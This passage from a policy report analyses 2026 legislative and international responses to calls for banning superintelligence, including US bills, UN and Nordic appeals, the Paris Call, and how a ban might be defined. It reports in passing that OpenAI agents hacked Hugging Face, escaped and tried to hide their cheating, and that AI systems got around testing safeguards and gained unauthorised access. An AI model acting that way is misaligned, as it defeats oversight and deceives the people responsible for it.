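As of early December, Casar and Sanders were the measure's only known sponsors, and there was no sign that a committee had held a hearing or a vote on it. In the Senate, it would probably go to the commerce committee, which received the data centre bill.

More unusually, several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Associated Press report on its launch, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and that people should not gamble on which. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, said he was not speaking for his employer but thought the current course would most probably end in an existential catastrophe. These endorsements show that some people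 who build AI systems would accept a ban, but they do not show how many of their colleagues agree.

Steve Bannon, who had signed the superintelligence statement, attended an AI conference with Sanders in mid-September. The two were already allied against data centres, but their alliance did not lead to a Republican sponsor in either chamber.

Several people who shared the sponsors' fears also stopped short of fully supporting the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". On the day of the launch, Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards but did not mention a ban.

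Even the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for something milder than a ban that month. It joined a broad coalition, including the Alliance, in signing a letter to Senate leaders about a law that senators were drafting. The letter, dated 16 September, was published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and no federal override of stronger state laws. They wrote that advanced AI poses catastrophic and plausibly existential risks, but did not ask for a prohibition. They called their demands a minimum, so the institute had not necessarily given up on a ban.

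### Both parties and the president

The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had failed to agree on much weaker rules. Cappelletti saw it mainly as a sign of where progressive Democrats were heading before the November midterms and the 2028 presidential election. The sponsors partly agreed. They wanted likely Democratic presidential candidates to take up the ban, and Sanders said that "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Kingdon would call this softening up, since a bill that cannot pass can still get politicians used to an idea.

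Republican leaders were less hostile to regulation than the bill's odds suggest. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said of frontier models that "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). Hawley and Blumenthal were urging congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, which Solender (2026) treated as an unusual show of agreement between the parties in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. On 10 September, Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. All of these efforts concerned guardrails, and no leading Republican came out for a ban.

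Trump was the larger obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus in Congress to his opposition. The day before the bill's launch, he told the United Nations General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that he would start calling AI "superintelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

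The president was therefore using the campaigners' word, superintelligence, for what America was racing China to reach. Rounds and Matheny had opposed the pause in 2023 because they did not expect other countries to stop. Trump's remarks go further, implying that America should want to get to superintelligence first and that a ban would be a mistake even if the country could enforce it.

The main objection to the bill also concerned China. Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. Sanders agreed that a ban would ultimately need Chinese cooperation. He recalled that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and urged Trump to do the same with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week. Reagan's treaty shows that rivals can agree on arms limits,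 but it restricted missiles that both sides already had. Neither government had to stop its own industry before the talks succeeded, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill would make American companies stop before any agreement was reached.

### The milder bills

On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in response to the same danger. The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, publish voluntary guidelines on using AI agents safely, according to the news site Common Dreams.

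The FRONTIER Act has a longer history, and its terms became stricter in the government's favor over time. In June, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had opposed the pause in 2023, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

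On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with five original cosponsors, including Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements, including risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. The bill was still meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones.

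Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits. This description fits the FRONTIER Act. If a committee did approve that act, a milder measure than the ban had already cleared committee, which the ban itself had still not done by December.

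By early December, Trahan had revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and two stronger proposals had appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

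Trahan's revised bill is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, goes further and would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Graham and Altman had discussed such a licence in the Senate in May 2023, more than three years before it appeared in one of the leading bills.

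The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American AI institute, could also limit how fast capabilities grow or what goes into developing a model, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people.

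| Proposal | Ban on superintelligence | Licence | Testing | Limits on capability growth | Known backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, permanent | Yes, after the pause | By a new department | Yes, through the pause | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No | No | By independent organisations | No | Trahan (Democrat) |
| MONITOR Act | No | Yes, before release | By independent organisations | No | Schiff (Democrat) |
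| SAFE AI Act, draft | No | No general licence, but models must meet standards | By government evaluators inside companies | Yes, if the regulator requires them | Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |

Beyer had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and a year later he was helping to draft a law that would let officials slow its development. With that change he gained a Republican partner, Maloy of Utah. The Sanders–Casar bill never had one. Beyer's draft would still let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt dangerous work almost immediately, although most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

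Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the first bill that directly deals with the pace of development, which is true only if one leaves out the Sanders–Casar bill. That bill's pause would be the most drastic limit on pace anyone has proposed in Congress. They count "three serious frontier AI bills", which do not include the ban. They are journalists who follow AI legislation closely and wanted it to be tougher, so the omission suggests that even sympathetic observers did not see the ban as a realistic option.

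In October *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought the bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim feared that passing it would close the policy window and delay stronger regulation. Kingdon's model supports this worry, because officials who have just passed a law tend to consider the problem dealt with, whether or not the law works.

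### State governments

Governors also acted in September, mostly through oversight. Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. Both are possible presidential candidates, as Cappelletti notes, so they have national reasons to show that they take the issue seriously. Neither is known to have proposed a ban on superintelligence. A state ban would have limited reach because a laboratory could move its work elsewhere. California has more influence than most states, though, since OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

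### Halting models without a law

While Congress drafted bills, the administration issued an executive order in June 2026 that called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order included an explicit statement that it imposed no licensing requirement.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. These controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology to foreigners, and foreigners can use an online AI model even if it never leaves the country. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concluded that the result amounted to licensing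 in practice.

Hashim and colleagues similarly write that Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also report that a White House group called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. By the end of 2026, the president, who saw no role for Congress, was therefore overseeing something like the approval system and audits that members of Congress were trying to put into law.

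These positions can be reconciled because Trump objects to Congress or other countries restricting AI, and the system leaves the decisions with his own officials. They can block a model one month and allow it the next. Companies have little basis for predicting those decisions, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A successor could also drop the system as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's order.

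In June, the American government stopped a leading company's most valuable product within days of the models' release, without a new law. This weakens one objection to a prohibition, that the government would never take such a step. But the order only kept the models from users and did not stop Anthropic from training the next ones, which both documents wanted governments to prevent.

### The United States on the steps of uptake

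| Problem or proposal | Highest step by early December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over advanced AI, as a problem | Put into bills | Hawley–Blumenthal and Sanders–Casar bills |
| Prohibition on superintelligence | Put into a bill | Sanders–Casar bill |
| Pause on advanced AI | Put into a bill | Same bill |
| Audits and incident reporting | Put into a bill, and perhaps passed by a committee | FRONTIER Act |
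| Licences before release | Put into a bill | MONITOR Act |
| Early government access to models | Adopted as government policy | Executive order of June 2026, voluntary for developers |
| Withdrawal of particular models | Adopted as government policy | Export controls, June to July 2026 |

The ban got as far in Washington as in London, though fewer politicians backed it. More than 70 British parliamentarians asked their prime minister to support Sobel's bill, whereas the American bill has two known sponsors. But Sanders has run for president twice and can reach far more voters than a British backbencher. Senators had only talked about a pause in 2023, but by 2026 it was in a bill.

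Sanders and Casar fit the attachment pattern well, since they presented the control problem and the ban as a package. Most of the other members who took up the problem in 2026 did not, and Beyer moved from calling for a prohibition to a draft without one. Congress's record looks more like substitution, with members proposing other measures instead of a ban, though none of those measures has become law.

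The White House is harder to classify. It adopted stronger measures than the British government did, but these count as substitution only if officials accepted the control problem, and Trump talked mainly about winning. Officials may have halted Anthropic's models because they were worried about hackers or foreign rivals.

All the bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, and a poll for Hashim and colleagues' newsletter found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down. This should help the milder bills more than the ban, which few Democrats have endorsed. Trump could veto either, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

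## How did other governments and international bodies respond?

Many other governments were more willing than the Trump administration to insist on human control of AI, and in September 2026 the leaders of about 20 countries did so together, without asking for a ban. Neither of the two main declarations that governments signed that autumn contains a prohibition or mentions superintelligence or the 2025 call to ban it.

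Some governments may still have responded directly to the superintelligence statement, for instance in reply to a parliamentary question. But the statement was not addressed to anyone, so no government was obliged to respond. When leaders and foreign ministries discussed slowing AI down in 2026, they were mostly reacting to newer events, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer and a weekend in September when several AI executives called for a slowdown.

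### Red lines

On 22 September 2025, a month before the superintelligence statement, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including Hinton and Bengio. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, and on how to enforce those limits. Their examples included putting AI in command of nuclear weapons and letting a system copy itself without human control.

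A red line of this kind forbids a use or a behaviour, whereas the superintelligence statement would forbid a whole class of system. Governments can therefore accept some red lines without stopping any laboratory's work. Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A red line against self-copying would affect developers more, but they could still train stronger models that did not copy themselves.

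Two days after Ressa's speech, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected central control of AI by international bodies. As of December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the signatories wanted.

### The United Nations in September 2026

On 21 September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, an expert body created by the UN General Assembly in 2025, published a brief on the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) summarised the panel's warning as a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. According to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), the panel also warned that current safeguards were "unravelling".

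The next day, in his farewell address to world leaders, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI and more safeguards. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted the leading AI countries to share information on new safety risks, and governments to set up a multilateral framework for managing them. Pacing is looser than a pause. It suggests that developers should go no faster than their safeguards allow, but Guterres did not say who would decide how fast that is.

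Less than an hour later, President Trump gave his speech against international control of AI. He said he would not stifle something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". He also dismissed the danger, comparing people who warn that AI will kill everyone with those who had warned about climate change, which he treated as a false alarm.

Other leaders disagreed with him. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil, who spoke before Trump, called for regulation of AI and large technology companies.

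In 2023 a British peer asked the Foreign Office how it would use the UN Security Council to seek a six-month halt. On 23 September 2026 the Council discussed how to control AI and heard from leaders of companies to which that halt would have applied. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Amodei warned that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The United States and China can each veto a Council resolution, so the Council could not order a halt unless both allowed it.

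### A call for control

In the same week, Norway and Finland led a joint appeal by heads of government and ministers. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 initial signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. By the next day, the list had grown to 21 countries and the Commission (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Aguirre's figure of 22 countries probably includes the Commission.

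The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Scientists and executives, they added, were warning that development could outpace governments' ability to manage the risks. They made three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
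2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise.
3. UN members should consider creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The leaders' third request fell far short of a ban. The superintelligence statement would keep developers below a certain level of capability, while the leaders' proposal would let developers cross a threshold and then have governments meet to discuss it. The leaders did not say what governments could do at such a meeting, and they had agreed only to explore creating the institution.

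The leaders' first two requests are closer to the safety protocols, audits and oversight in the pause letter than to anything in the 2025 statement. This looks like substitution, but the evidence is weaker than in London, where the government had turned down a specific bill. The leaders who signed the Nordic appeal may never have considered a ban.

The Future of Life Institute also went beyond its demand for a prohibition. Aguirre, by then its president, welcomed the calls for pacing but wanted every country to require licences before both development and release. He also wanted criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to build more capable AI, which then builds its own successors. Four days later, the institute's policy director also focused on recursive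 self-improvement in his reply to the leaders, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026).

Limits on recursive self-improvement would have a practical advantage over a ban on superintelligence because a regulator could examine an existing practice, since companies already use AI to develop AI. If recursive self-improvement is also the most likely route to superintelligence, stopping it would achieve much of what the 2025 signatories wanted.

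### The European Union

Ursula von der Leyen, who signed the leaders' appeal for the Commission, had already raised the subject in her State of the Union speech that month. Members of the European Parliament had mixed reactions to her idea that Europe could shape the AI race. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), the main doubt was that most leading developers are based outside Europe.

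In September 2026, Brando Benifei, one of the twelve MEPs who had answered the pause letter, argued that the EU had the power to lead on a global treaty on AI, according to Euronews' *EU has 'the power' to lead on 'global treaty on AI'* (2026).

The European Parliament debated global AI governance on 22 October 2026, exactly a year after the superintelligence statement came out. None of the speakers quoted in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) asked for a ban on superintelligence, but two proposed far-reaching international controls.

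Sergey Lagodinsky, a German MEP, wanted a "strategic AI restraint treaty" like those of the arms control era. It would have binding rules and include the United States and China. He suggested building it on the Hiroshima AI Process, under which the G7 countries agreed voluntary principles for AI developers in 2023. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. He also wanted incident reports, liability and compulsory testing before AI systems go on sale.

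A restraint treaty could include a ban, depending on what the parties agreed to restrain. Voss's system would let companies sell whatever passed the tests. Both proposals depend on being able to verify compliance.

Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, was more cautious. He wanted to work with other countries on model evaluation, verification and AI security, and pointed to the many forums that already discuss AI. The Swedish centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" for demanding more rules while European developers fell behind. Lagodinsky replied that AI agents were escaping from their test environments.

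MEPs also argued about a much milder measure, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. The Commission had withdrawn the proposal. Síkela said the Commission had supported it but the member states had been very reluctant. So a proposal may fail in Brussels even when it would not require developers to stop anything, which makes the ban's absence from the debate weaker evidence that MEPs thought the problem of control unsolvable.

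On 12 November the Parliament passed a resolution that included a call for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security. The vote was 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). The Parliament's constitutional affairs committee had earlier backed an AI agreement inspired by nuclear non-proliferation.

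Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most members may not acquire nuclear weapons, but all may use nuclear power. A similar treaty on AI could forbid superintelligence and leave ordinary AI alone, which is roughly what thezvi took the 2025 statement to mean. But the nuclear treaty also let five countries keep their weapons, and an AI treaty with the same exception would exempt the countries where most of the danger arises.

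The European Parliament's vote takes an international agreement on AI to the fourth step of uptake, one further than a ban has reached in London or Washington. But support for an agreement is weaker than the vote suggests, because most of the resolution was about how EU institutions and public administrations use AI, and members could vote for it without caring much about a treaty. The resolution is also not binding.

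### Canada

In early September, a researcher left Anthropic and said that people in the industry feared AI could "kill us all". Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, responded that the government was following the matter and that solutions existed, as reported in The Canadian Press' *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026).

Wildavsky's argument implied that the danger would be neglected, but Solomon described it as one that people could do something about, without relying on a ban. The researcher's warning and the minister's reply may both be sincere, because testing and reporting can reduce a risk even if no one has solved alignment.

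On 17 September, The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reported that Canada had to decide where it stood between AI executives who wanted action and an American president who vehemently opposed it. Six days later, Solomon said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety. He had met ministers from other countries after Prime Minister Mark Carney spoke to their leaders, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026). Carney signed the Nordic appeal and, in November, the declaration that President Macron organised in Paris. Both concern safety in general, so they are not replies to the call for a ban.

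### China

Several well-known Chinese scientists signed the superintelligence statement, including Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. Both work at Tsinghua University, a state university. Their signatures do not commit the Chinese government. At most, they suggest that prominent people there could support a ban without the authorities stopping them.

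China's official policy favours both human control of AI and rapid development. In October 2023 Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. On 1 November 2025, ten days after the superintelligence statement, he promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China had proposed the organization that July, and its purposes include coordinating rules and spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries. Neither initiative would stop anyone from developing superintelligence.

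China's foreign ministry sounded hostile to a slowdown on 14 September 2026. Amodei, Altman and Musk had called on AI companies over the weekend to slow frontier development, and Amodei had also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. Asked about this, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

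The English word makes Guo sound dismissive of the dangers of AI. In the Chinese report, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (Wu and Cao, 2026), he criticises the spread of various "threat narratives". Since the question included Amodei's claim about China, he may have meant warnings about China as much as warnings about AI. He did not say whether China would join a slowdown, and nobody asked him about a ban, so his remarks show little about how Beijing would respond to the treaty that Hunt and Sanders wanted.

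### The Paris Call

Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, most of them by video. The result was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Governments and companies both signed it, and they made these main commitments:

- Together they will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control.
- They will publish evaluation findings that are not sensitive, in a standard format.
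- Developers will disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and will support independent evaluation "where appropriate".
- They will share information about serious incidents.
- Governments will give whistleblowers confidential ways to raise concerns.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) includes one promise that comes close to the pause letter. Developers will install mechanisms to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", with restrictions, pauses and shutdowns given as examples. A company that keeps this promise will be able to halt a training run, but it can decide for itself whether to do so.

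The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. That promise matters much more in the EU, where the AI Act applies, than it does for OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, where Congress has passed no such standards for frontier AI.

The French Center for AI Safety, which had helped to organise the red-lines appeal, complained that the Paris Call was too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the signatories did not agree on shared limits on risk, which the red-lines campaigners had wanted from governments by the end of the year. Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, supported the text, though it is much weaker than the prohibition Bengio wants.

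The United States and China did not sign the Paris call, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Google and Meta did not sign either. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and notes that others could still join. The Dutch government's page from the following day lists nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Unlike the Canadian version, the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the urgent priorities.

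| Government | Nordic appeal, first list (21 September) | Paris Call, Dutch list (10 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Signed | Signed |
| Germany, European Commission | Signed | Not listed |
| Britain, France, Japan, Sierra Leone | Not listed | Signed |
| United States, China | Not listed | Not listed |

### A deadline for a global framework

On 23 November, two weeks after the Paris meeting, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Euronews covered the appeal the next day in *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). In September he had proposed a framework without a date, so the deadline was the main change. He did not adopt the call for a prohibition.

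UN Secretary-General António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press governments for an agreement during most of 2027. Britain will hold the G20 presidency for much of that year and has its own plans for talks on AI. The General Assembly could endorse a framework by majority vote even if the United States opposed it, but it could not force the United States or China to apply the framework to their AI laboratories.

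## Can a ban on superintelligence be defined and enforced?

To ban superintelligence, a government would have to define what it was forbidding and find a way to catch violators. The superintelligence statement included neither a definition of the ban's scope nor a means of enforcement. Two bills attempt to provide both, the Sanders–Casar bill in Washington and Alex Sobel's bill in London, but neither has advanced beyond its introduction.

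A legal definition of "superintelligence" matters because people use the word loosely. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* points out that technology companies have turned it into a marketing term, and President Trump now uses it for AI in general.

### The American bill

Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives a two-part definition of superintelligence. A system would qualify if its capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The first part includes any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level, so a developer could not escape the ban by adding safeguards that are easy to remove.

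The sponsors seem to have narrowed the first part before they presented the finished bill on 23 September 2026. Stan describes a system that beats human performance in "most" domains or tasks. Cappelletti and Roll Call also write that the system must exceed human ability, and none of the three mentions systems that only match it. These are journalists' paraphrases, but the difference is important because a ban on systems that match people would cover artificial general intelligence, which several companies openly aim to build and which Greg Brockman thought OpenAI might already have built.

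The bill's pause has a simpler trigger. According to Stan, it would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a threshold that the EU's AI Act also uses and that GPT-4 had probably already passed. Once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle. Sanders and Casar also want it to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

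It is less clear what would happen to a system with only some of the warning signs. Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify the system's own functions. Stan, however, describes self-modification as a sign the department should watch for. If these characteristics are enough to make a system illegal, the bill would outlaw some existing systems. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating, as Axios notes, so they could presumably deceive people.

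Anyone who tried to break or get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a sentence the sponsors compare to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced closure and legal dissolution, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Because the penalties cover attempts, prosecutors could act before anyone had built a superintelligence.

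The bill would also make it American policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere, through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls.

### The British draft

ControlAI defined superintelligence by the threat it poses to the state, without mentioning human intelligence. Under its draft, a superintelligence is an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police.

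The draft is not an official parliamentary text. MPs can present a private member's bill by title alone and supply the text later, and it is unclear whether Parliament has printed this one. Pinsent Masons, writing after Sobel introduced the bill, quotes a definition that differs from ControlAI's by one word ("capability" instead of "capabilities"), so the two texts are probably the same or very close.

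It would be a crime to develop a superintelligence on purpose, to recklessly disregard the risk of developing one, or to deploy or operate one. A developer could not use good intentions or compliance with a voluntary code as a defense.

Since a prosecution would come too late once a superintelligence existed, ControlAI also wrote rules for three kinds of "precursor":

- Resources must include computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who used it, how much they used and for what purpose, and any supplier would have to report suspected crimes.
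- Skills must include attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, when an AI system can do these things without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them, such as filtering the training data.
- Accelerants must include automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI and no person approves each stage in advance.

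These rules are stricter than they look. Deliberately improving a precursor skill counts as facilitating superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. That could apply to a programmer who makes an AI agent better at running a business by itself, if the agent could earn enough to buy services or hire people. Automated AI research carries the same maximum sentence. The AI Security Institute told Andy Burnham in November that companies were already using AI to build their next models. Those companies might have to change how they work, at least by having people approve more of the stages.

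The draft sets no numerical thresholds for computing power or skills. The Home Secretary would set them by regulation and could update them without a new act, which is useful when the technology changes this fast. But MPs would be voting on a law with a possible life sentence before they knew which test results might count against a developer.

Inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI system without its developer watching. The Home Secretary could also order a developer to stop a dangerous activity for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had not broken any rule. A company that developed a superintelligence would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, and the court would normally order the model destroyed.

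All of this would apply only if a substantial part of the work, or control over it, was in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, would be the most affected. The draft would also require British ministers to seek a worldwide ban and to hold an international meeting on the subject every six months.

The text also needs corrections. For example, the clause that sets the fine for ignoring the precautions refers to the wrong subsection, which covers the minister's duty to review an assessment.

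| | Superintelligence statement | Sanders–Casar bill | ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | AI that exceeds humans in most domains, or could disempower humanity | AI that can seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the state |
| Limits on weaker systems | None | Pause, then charters, from 10²⁵ operations | Rules on computing power, four skills and automated AI research |
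| Longest prison sentence | None stated | 20 years | Life |
| Condition for lifting the ban | Scientific consensus and public support | None; permanent | None; permanent |

### Testing a current model

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is a good model to test these definitions on because the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it first overall in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 74.2 percent, when allowed to use tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent.

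The 2023 letter called for a pause on training any system more powerful than GPT-4. Fable 5.2 is far more powerful, even allowing for the help it got from tools, so the pause would have covered its training.

The model does not meet the definition in the superintelligence statement. Probably no single person could score 74 percent on an exam that runs from ancient inscriptions to hummingbird anatomy, but the specialists who wrote the questions know the answers in their own fields, including the answers to the quarter or so that the model got wrong. An exam also covers only one kind of cognitive work. The statement requires AI to outperform all humans on essentially all of it, including work that takes months and has no answer key.

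The American bill is harder to apply. A prosecutor using the wording of the September summary could argue that Fable 5.2 at least matches people across a broad range of tasks. The defence would ask which people, since the model beats most adults at mathematics but may not beat the best specialist in a given field. Under the finished text, the court would have to decide whether the model exceeds people in most domains, and there is no agreed list of domains. The pause is much easier to apply. Frontier developers rarely publish how much computation they used, but a model so much stronger than GPT-4 almost certainly took more than 10²⁵ operations.

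Exam scores don't help with the British definition, because they don't measure whether a model could defeat or evade the police and the army. Fable 5.2 probably couldn't defeat or evade them on a scale that would seriously damage national security, but its developers could still be prosecuted under the rules on precursors. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model because it was so good at hacking, and in June it released the first Claude Fable, a model of the same class with added safeguards. If Anthropic had done that work in Britain under ControlAI's draft, a court would presume that any material improvement in the model's ability to attack computer systems independently created a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. Prosecutors would then have to show only that Anthropic had failed to consider that risk properly, or had gone ahead when a reasonable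 developer would have stopped.

| Test | Does it cover Claude Fable 5.2? |
|---|---|
| Pause letter: more powerful than GPT-4 | Yes |
| Superintelligence statement | No |
| American bill, September summary: matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks | Arguably |
| American bill, finished text: exceeds people in most domains | Disputable |
| American bill, pause: 10²⁵ operations or more | Almost certainly |
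| British draft, definition of superintelligence | Probably not |
| British draft, rules on precursor skills | Possibly, for work done in Britain |

The tests based on computation or on comparison with GPT-4 give clear answers, but they cover models that millions of people already use. The definitions of superintelligence itself are closer to what the 2025 signatories feared, but much harder for a court to apply. A developer also needs to know before training a model whether it will be legal, but nobody can test a model's capabilities before it is trained.

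### Perplexity as a limit

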